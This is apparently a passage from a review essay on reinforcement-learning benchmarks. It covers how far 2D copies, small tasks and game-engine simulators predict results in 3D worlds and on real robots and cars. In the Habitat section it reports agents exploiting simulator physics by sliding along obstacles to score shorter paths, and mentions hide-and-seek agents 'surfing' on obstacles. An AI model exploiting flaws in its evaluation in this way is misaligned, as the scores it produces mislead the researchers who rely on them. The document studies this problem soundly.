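Burchi and colleagues made a 2D copy of Memory Maze, the 3D test in which an agent keeps returning to coloured objects. They wanted to try out their method of learning during the test before using it in 3D. In the copy, the agent sees the 3 × 3 squares around it from above, plus a border in the colour of the next target. This view is 75 numbers, compared with 12,288 for a 64 × 64 colour image. With learning during the test, R2I takes about 4 minutes to run one episode in the largest 2D maze, roughly a tenth of the time it takes in 3D.

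They trained the agents Dreamer, R2I and TWISTER (a relative of Dreamer built on a transformer) for 100 million steps in both versions. The table shows scores in the largest maze as a percentage of a human player's score in the same version.

| Agent | 2D | 2D, learning during the test | 3D | 3D, learning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 23 | 92 | 9 | 12 |
| TWISTER | 36 | 119 | 34 | 47 |
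| R2I | 85 | 122 | 30 | 43 |

Learning during the test helped all three agents in both the 2D copy and the 3D maze, but the 2D results were not a reliable measure of how much it would help in 3D. Dreamer's score quadrupled in 2D, almost to the human level, and stayed very low in 3D. R2I was far ahead of TWISTER in 2D but slightly behind it in 3D, so the 2D results also gave the wrong ranking of those two agents for this maze.

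When the agents do not learn during the test, the four maze sizes give twelve pairs to compare. Eight pairs ranked in the same order in the 2D and 3D versions. Two of the other four were close to ties in 3D, so chance could explain those two disagreements.

Burchi and colleagues point out that a given spot always looks the same in a 2D copy, whereas in 3D its appearance depends on the direction the agent is facing. An agent that returns to a 3D junction from the other side has to recognise it from a view it may never have seen. Following the shortest routes earns 311 points in the largest 2D maze but only 88 in the 3D maze with the same floor plan. If the episodes are equally long, each trip takes about 3.5 times as many steps in 3D, so the agent also has to remember what it has seen over correspondingly more steps.

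Even so, the copy helps explain why Dreamer with learning during the test failed in 3D. The agent could evidently handle a floor plan of this size when the observations were easy to interpret, so its failure probably comes from the images, the longer delays or both.

### Hard games with simple graphics

Simple graphics don't make a task easy. Three 2D alternatives to game-engine worlds cover much of the same ground:

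- **Procgen** consists of 16 games with randomly generated levels and varying textures. Like Obstacle Tower, it tests whether agents can handle new levels, but the agent can usually see most of what matters.
- **MiniGrid** is a set of small navigation tasks on a grid, in which the agent sees only the squares in front of it. It is popular for testing memory because agents learn much faster there than in 3D.
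- **Craftax** builds on Crafter, a 2D version of Minecraft's cycle of gathering, crafting and survival.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter as a way to get results in hours. Matthews and colleagues rewrote the game to run about 250 times as fast. A standard PPO agent trained on the faster version earned 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes. The original rules allowed only a million steps, so Crafter had mainly tested how well agents learn from little experience.

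They responded by making the game harder. Craftax has nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. Potion effects change every episode, so the agent has to experiment and remember the results. One developer, who knew the rules thoroughly and could pause before every move, needed about five hours of play to complete everything in one run for the first time. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward.

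Matthews and colleagues consider Procgen and MiniGrid too simple to challenge current methods, and Minecraft too slow for most research groups. They built a competing benchmark, so they have an interest in saying so. They drop images for a more general reason. They argue that exploration and memory don't depend on how the agent receives its information, and that images only add the separate problem of learning to see.

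Park, Cho and Ahn make a similar case against Minecraft in *CrafterDojo* (2025). An agent that fails there may have misread the scene, steered badly, got lost or planned badly, and the score doesn't show which. Crafter removes most of the problems with misreading the scene and steering badly. But it lacks Minecraft's huge supply of recorded play, so Park and colleagues had to train expert agents and record 20,000 of their games before they could train a model by imitation.

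Dropping the 3D view can remove the hard part of a task. In Crafter, the agent looks down on a map where no block hides another. In Minecraft, finding diamonds hidden in rock was the main obstacle for language models that already knew the recipes, and a view from above removes that obstacle.

### Do small benchmarks pick the same winners?

Researchers often use a benchmark to choose between learning methods. A simpler benchmark is good enough for this if it ranks the methods in the same order as a more complex one, even if the scores differ. The best evidence comes from Atari games, which are 2D, so it applies to 3D worlds only by analogy.

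*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) repeated a well-known study on a small scale. The original study used 57 Atari games to test the value of each of the six improvements that Rainbow adds to deep Q-learning. Training on one game takes about five days on a graphics card, so training a single agent five times on every game takes 34,200 hours. *Revisiting Rainbow* instead used four simple control problems, which took at most two hours each on an ordinary processor, and *MinAtar* (2019), a set of five Atari games reduced to 10 × 10 grids, which took 12 to 14 hours per game.

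Overall, combining all six improvements also worked best on the small tasks. The results differed for one improvement, which has the network predict the whole range of possible future rewards instead of their average. It helped in the original study, but on the small tasks, adding it to plain deep Q-learning sometimes made the agent worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better.

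Another way to save computing is to run fewer games of the same kind. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) used published scores of 62 algorithms to find the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57 Atari games. The prediction is typically within about 10% of the true median, which is accurate enough to separate a strong method from a weak one, but not to rank two similar ones. For example, IQN's true median is 237 and Rainbow's is 227, but the predicted medians are 215 and 225, which reverses their order.

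The choice of games matters more than their number. Seven games that DeepMind used in an early paper predict the median score with an error of about 39%, compared with 27% for one well-chosen game. Some games, such as Pong, predict almost nothing because most algorithms reach the maximum score. The prediction formula also depends on the algorithms used to fit it. For the newer agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), the true median differed significantly from the prediction.

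A test that uses less computing usually also involves less training, which can change which algorithm performs best. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) showed that algorithms may rank differently with little training data than with plenty, and that research which ignored this had drawn wrong conclusions. But small runs can predict large ones if researchers measure how performance grows instead of assuming that the ranking stays the same. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted such growth curves in Craftax and in Starpilot, a Procgen game. The curves accurately predicted results, and the best settings, for runs with up to 100 times as much computing. Each curve applies to one game, so a small run in Craftax predicts a large run in Craftax but not one in Minecraft.

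Algorithm rankings can also change when the game stays the same. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms that learn by imitating experts in simulated control tasks. The algorithms' order depended on whether the experts were people, scripts, planning programs or trained agents. Rankings from different kinds of expert agreed less than rankings from random groups of datasets of the same size.

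### Which questions need three dimensions?

Craftax and the small memory tasks can test whether an agent can store a clue, replace an old one, follow a long chain of recipes or learn rules that change in each episode. They don't need a 3D engine, they use a fraction of the compute, and failures on them are easier to explain. Comparisons of memory networks should start with these tasks, because a network that can't hold one clue in a T-maze is unlikely to remember a 3D maze.

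Occlusion, where one object hides another, is a borderline case. A grid world can hide whatever lies behind a wall or outside the agent's view, which is enough for many memory tests. It can't show an object half hidden behind another, or one that comes into view only when the agent steps sideways. The screens in the Animal-AI tests and the rock around Minecraft's diamonds hide objects in this way.

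Testing whether an agent recognises a place from a new direction requires a first-person view, but a flat world of tiles may be enough. The 2D and 3D memory mazes differed most clearly on this ability. A ray-casting simulator could test it at several times the speed of Doom, once somebody has found out why agents do so badly in the simulator's easiest Lab maze.

Camera control matters when the agent has to aim, or decide where to look while doing something else. Small control errors can also have larger effects in 3D than in 2D. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) describes pairs of simulated agents whose controllers evolved in a 2D simulator. One controller's slight bias towards turning right had no measurable effect in 2D. In the 3D simulator, the same bias coincided with long stretches of turning in one direction and getting stuck, which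 a test in 2D alone would have missed.

The clearest reason to use a full 3D engine is to test how agents handle height. In DeepMind Lab, one laser-tag level has a sloping floor that forces the agent to look up and down, and two others have pits to jump over. A grid or a ray-cast maze has no equivalent. Tests in a flat world would not have shown that many Animal-AI agents had trouble with food high in their view.

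## Do results hold outside the game?

A 3D engine can test how an agent handles aiming, height and hidden objects, but its world is still much simpler than a real building or street. Someone who wants to put an agent into a robot or car may draw any of three conclusions from a high game score: that the agent will do about as well in reality, that it will still beat the agents it beat in the game, or that training in the game was useful preparation.

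Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of their attempts in a game, and in 60%, 50% and 40% on a robot. The game scores are 30 percentage points too high but rank the agents correctly, so they are good enough for choosing an agent but not for deciding whether that agent is ready. To find out how well game scores match robot scores, researchers have to run the same agents on matching tasks in both places. To find out whether training in the game helped, they also have to compare the agent on the robot with one trained in some other way.

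### What game engines simplify

In DeepMind Lab, an agent picks up an apple by touching it, whereas a robot has to locate the apple, grasp it and lift it without dropping it. Newer engines can simulate weight and friction, but the supplement to *UnrealZoo* says that its worlds prioritize visuals over precise physics, and that agents can mostly handle only objects prepared in advance.

Simulated movement is often too exact. When an agent commands a 25 cm step, the simulator usually moves it exactly 25 cm, but *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same series of commands can leave a real robot in very different places. Simulated agents often receive their exact position as well. The robot in that study had to stop within 20 cm of its goal, but its position estimates from wheels and motion sensors were wrong by about 40 cm. The researchers replaced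 its arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to 7 cm.

Light also causes problems. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), people who test self-driving systems at several companies said that simulators still reproduce shadows, reflections and surface materials badly. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a robot moving through a university building failed to detect glass walls.

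Other simplifications are meant to help the player. In many games, a player who walks into a wall at an angle slides along it instead of stopping, which makes the controls feel smooth.

In 2018, Juliani and colleagues criticised DeepMind Lab's dated graphics and physics. They also objected that it allows only a first-person view because its engine was made for shooters. That rules out many useful tasks, such as controlling an arm under a fixed overhead camera. They consider realistic physics essential for moving a policy to a robot, but their example of the board game Go suggests that some tests can do without it. Testing whether an agent remembers where a goal was, for instance, does not require realistic objects. The interviews with testers led to a similar conclusion, that a simulator can be adequate for testing a car's planning but unsuitable for testing its perception.

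### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues proposed judging a simulator by how well it predicts real-world results, not by how realistic it looks. They tested Habitat, the simulator of scanned houses in which Wijmans and colleagues trained their blind agents. Habitat is research software, not a commercial game engine, but it handled collisions the way many games do.

Researchers put cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera to make a copy in Habitat. Nine agents then had to reach given coordinates, both in the room, on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, and in the copies. The agents shared one network design but differed in their inputs (colour, depth, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each agent attempted five routes three times in each arrangement,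 for a total of 405 real trips and 405 simulated ones. The real trips took 40.5 hours.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the ordinary Pearson correlation. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, it is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a correlation near 0 means simulated scores do not predict real ones. For the three agents above, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated score is 30 points too high.

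With the settings of a 2019 contest that took place entirely in Habitat, the correlation between success rates in the simulated copy and on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the copy, but their success on the robot varied widely. This mismatch led the researchers to examine the simulator, and they found that agents were exploiting the way it let them slide along obstacles. An agent would drive into an obstacle at an angle, slide along it and come out further on. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even when that line passed through the obstacle, so it recorded some routes as shorter than the shortest possible one. On the real robot, bump sensors stop the wheels on contact.

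The researchers then switched off sliding in the copy and reran the same nine agents. Path efficiency in the table is the measure Wijmans and colleagues used for their blind agents.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reality, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with reality, path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
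| Average path efficiency in the copy (0.57 on the robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Even with sliding on, the agent with the best path efficiency in the simulated copy (0.81) was also the best on the robot (0.74). But two other agents scored 0.80 in the copy and only 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot, so the flawed simulator gave nearly equal scores to agents whose real performance differed widely.

The correlation after the correction, 0.844, is probably a little too high. Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off with eleven levels of random movement error and picked the combination that best matched these nine agents in this room, but did not check it on other agents or rooms. With only nine agents, the true correlation could also plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best match had no movement error, although real robots move inexactly. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model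 of the error was wrong.

Other researchers ran into the same flaw. *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that agents trained in Habitat and run on the same type of robot in unfamiliar places tended to get stuck when they tried to slide along real walls. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because the agent pursues the right goal, but by a method that works only in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues also mention another such exploit, in which OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to "surf" on top of obstacles.

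DeepMind Lab also has sliding on by default. This does not spoil comparisons inside Lab, since human players slide too, but it means that brushing against a wall hinders an agent less than it would a robot. Nobody can calculate Kadian and colleagues' correlation for an ordinary Lab maze without first building a physical version, because the maze copies no real place.

### A Unity track and its real copy

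Correcting the physics is not enough if the images are wrong. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems using a small model car on indoor tracks and copies of those tracks built in Unity. One was an end-to-end neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, trained on nearly 180,000 images from the real track. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

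| Track | End-to-end, real | End-to-end, Unity | Modular, real | Modular, Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the track with the bend, the modular system did better in Unity, but the end-to-end system did better on the real floor. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end system failed every time, which the Unity results did not predict. There were few runs, and the difference on the real bend between 0 of 5 and 4 of 8 could be chance. The end-to-end system's change from no failures to five out of five is much harder to explain by chance.

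The simulated car handled differently from the real one; its left turns, for example, were 45% too tight. But Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the wrong verdicts mostly to perception. The end-to-end network had trouble in simulation because it had learned from real images, and Unity's looked different. The real depth sensor missed obstacles that the simulated one detected, which caused the modular system trouble in reality. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in either setting.

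Lambertenghi and colleagues also tried drawing simulated obstacles into the real camera and depth images while the real car drove. This reproduced the real failure counts on all three tracks. The method still needs a real car, so it loses much of simulation's cost advantage. They add that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap between simulation and reality.

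In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of error "false confidence", when a simulator misses failures that happen in reality, and "false alarms", when it produces failures that don't. The modular system on the bend is an example of false confidence, and the end-to-end system of a false alarm. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed compared more than one of four things with reality: the sensor data, the system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcomes. The researchers warn that adding real footage or reducing one discrepancy does not show that simulated and real tests will give the same verdict.

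### The right order with the wrong scores

Most of the recent measurements concern robot arms and use simulators made for robotics. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) simulated a table fitted with a cheap 3D-printed arm and ran five policies on both the simulated and the real arm, with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room. The policies ranked in the same order on both, but their simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. Simulators can also understate success, as in *DREAM* (2026), where the policies again ranked correctly but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case.

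When a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests, the match is weaker evidence if there are few policies. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match the real order once in 120 times. *DREAM* had three policies, so the chance was one in six on each of its two tasks. The real order can be uncertain too. On Hickok's real arm, an agent based on a language model succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and one of its rivals in 24. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in three.

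Some ranking mistakes matter more than others, so these studies report a "mean maximum rank violation". *SimFoundry* (2026) defines a policy's violation as the largest difference in real success between it and any policy the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages the violations over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed in 60%, 55% and 20% of attempts. A simulator that swaps the first two has violations of 5, 5 and 0 points, averaging 3.3. One that swaps the last two has violations of 0, 35 and 35, averaging 23.3. An ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 for both simulators, although only the second could lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

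*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most extensive comparison, with five policies, nine table-top tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. It varied the lighting, layout, instruction wording and objects. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for the simulator SIMPLER, 0.58 for another and 0.70 for the best. SIMPLER had agreed well with real robots in earlier work, so good agreement in one set-up is weak evidence of good agreement in another.

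Giving the policies a little practice in the best simulator raised its average correlation with real-world results to 0.875. More practice did not help further. With 20 demonstrations per task, the simulator was worse at predicting which kinds of change would hurt the policies in reality than it was with no practice. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulator's simple scenes.

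A high correlation between simulated and real scores may also reflect differences between tasks rather than between agents. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across 22 robot-task combinations, with simulated scores between 0.11 below and 0.08 above the real ones. This is good evidence that simulated scores show which tasks are hard, but not that they could distinguish two similar agents. *X2Real* (2026) tests a single policy on many tasks and reports a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but 0.74 with three precision tasks included. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. It succeeded in putting a spoon in a bowl in both, but with different arm movements, so matching success rates can hide different behaviour.

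Comparisons for navigation are fewer and smaller. Chua and colleagues' robot found the requested object in 45.5% of 66 attempts, against 53.9% reported for the same method in simulation. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%, so the gap may be due to chance. The simulated attempts also took place in different buildings, which could explain even a real gap.

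### Training in a game and working outside it

An agent can learn something useful in a simulator even when its scores there are poor predictors of its scores elsewhere. It may also fail as soon as the images change. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026) fed real camera images to driving agents trained in CARLA, a city simulator built on Unreal. The agents hesitated and barely used the accelerator.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the textures, lighting, physics and positions of objects so widely during training that reality looks like one more variation. Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to the robot's body in *The One RING*. They trained an agent to find objects in AI2-THOR, a house simulator built on the Unity engine. They represented the robot as an invisible box with one or two cameras and generated a million versions with different sizes, points of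 rotation and camera angles. The agent first imitated expert routes and then practised by reinforcement learning.

The agent averaged a 72.1% success rate across five simulated robot set-ups it had not trained on. An earlier agent, trained on a single robot, reached 82.0% with that robot but only 21.5% with a smaller one. The new agent reached 66.5% with the smaller robot. On four real robots, including one with legs, the new agent succeeded in 78.9% of attempts without any real-world training. The simulated and real averages come from different robots and tasks, so the higher real-world figure probably doesn't mean that real robots are easier. Each robot's own control software carried out the agent's simple commands, such as "move 20 cm", so the agent never had to learn to drive the motors.

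This is strong evidence that a policy trained in a game engine can work in real buildings. It does not show that simulated practice is better than real practice, because the agents it was compared with had also learned in simulation. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) makes that comparison by testing versions of one navigation agent on real indoor routes. But the version with real data learned by copying recorded drives, while those with simulated data also learned from corrections to their mistakes, so the experiment compares training methods as well as data. The researchers see these corrections as simulation's main advantage, because collecting them on a large scale with a real robot is impractical.

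Real-world tests can also be too easy to show which agent is better. *UnrealZoo* trained one agent to follow a person in a single Unreal world and another in eight. In a different simulator, the first succeeded in 65% of attempts and the second in 80%. On a real wheeled robot, both succeeded in all five trials. The paper therefore added two measures of how well the robot kept the person in view, but at face value they favour different agents. Both agents use a map of labelled objects instead of raw colours, which may be why they still worked when moved from Unreal to a real street.

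Practice in a rebuilt city improved agents' performance in the real Grand Theft Auto V. This is transfer from one game to another, so it doesn't show whether the agents would also do better on physical streets.
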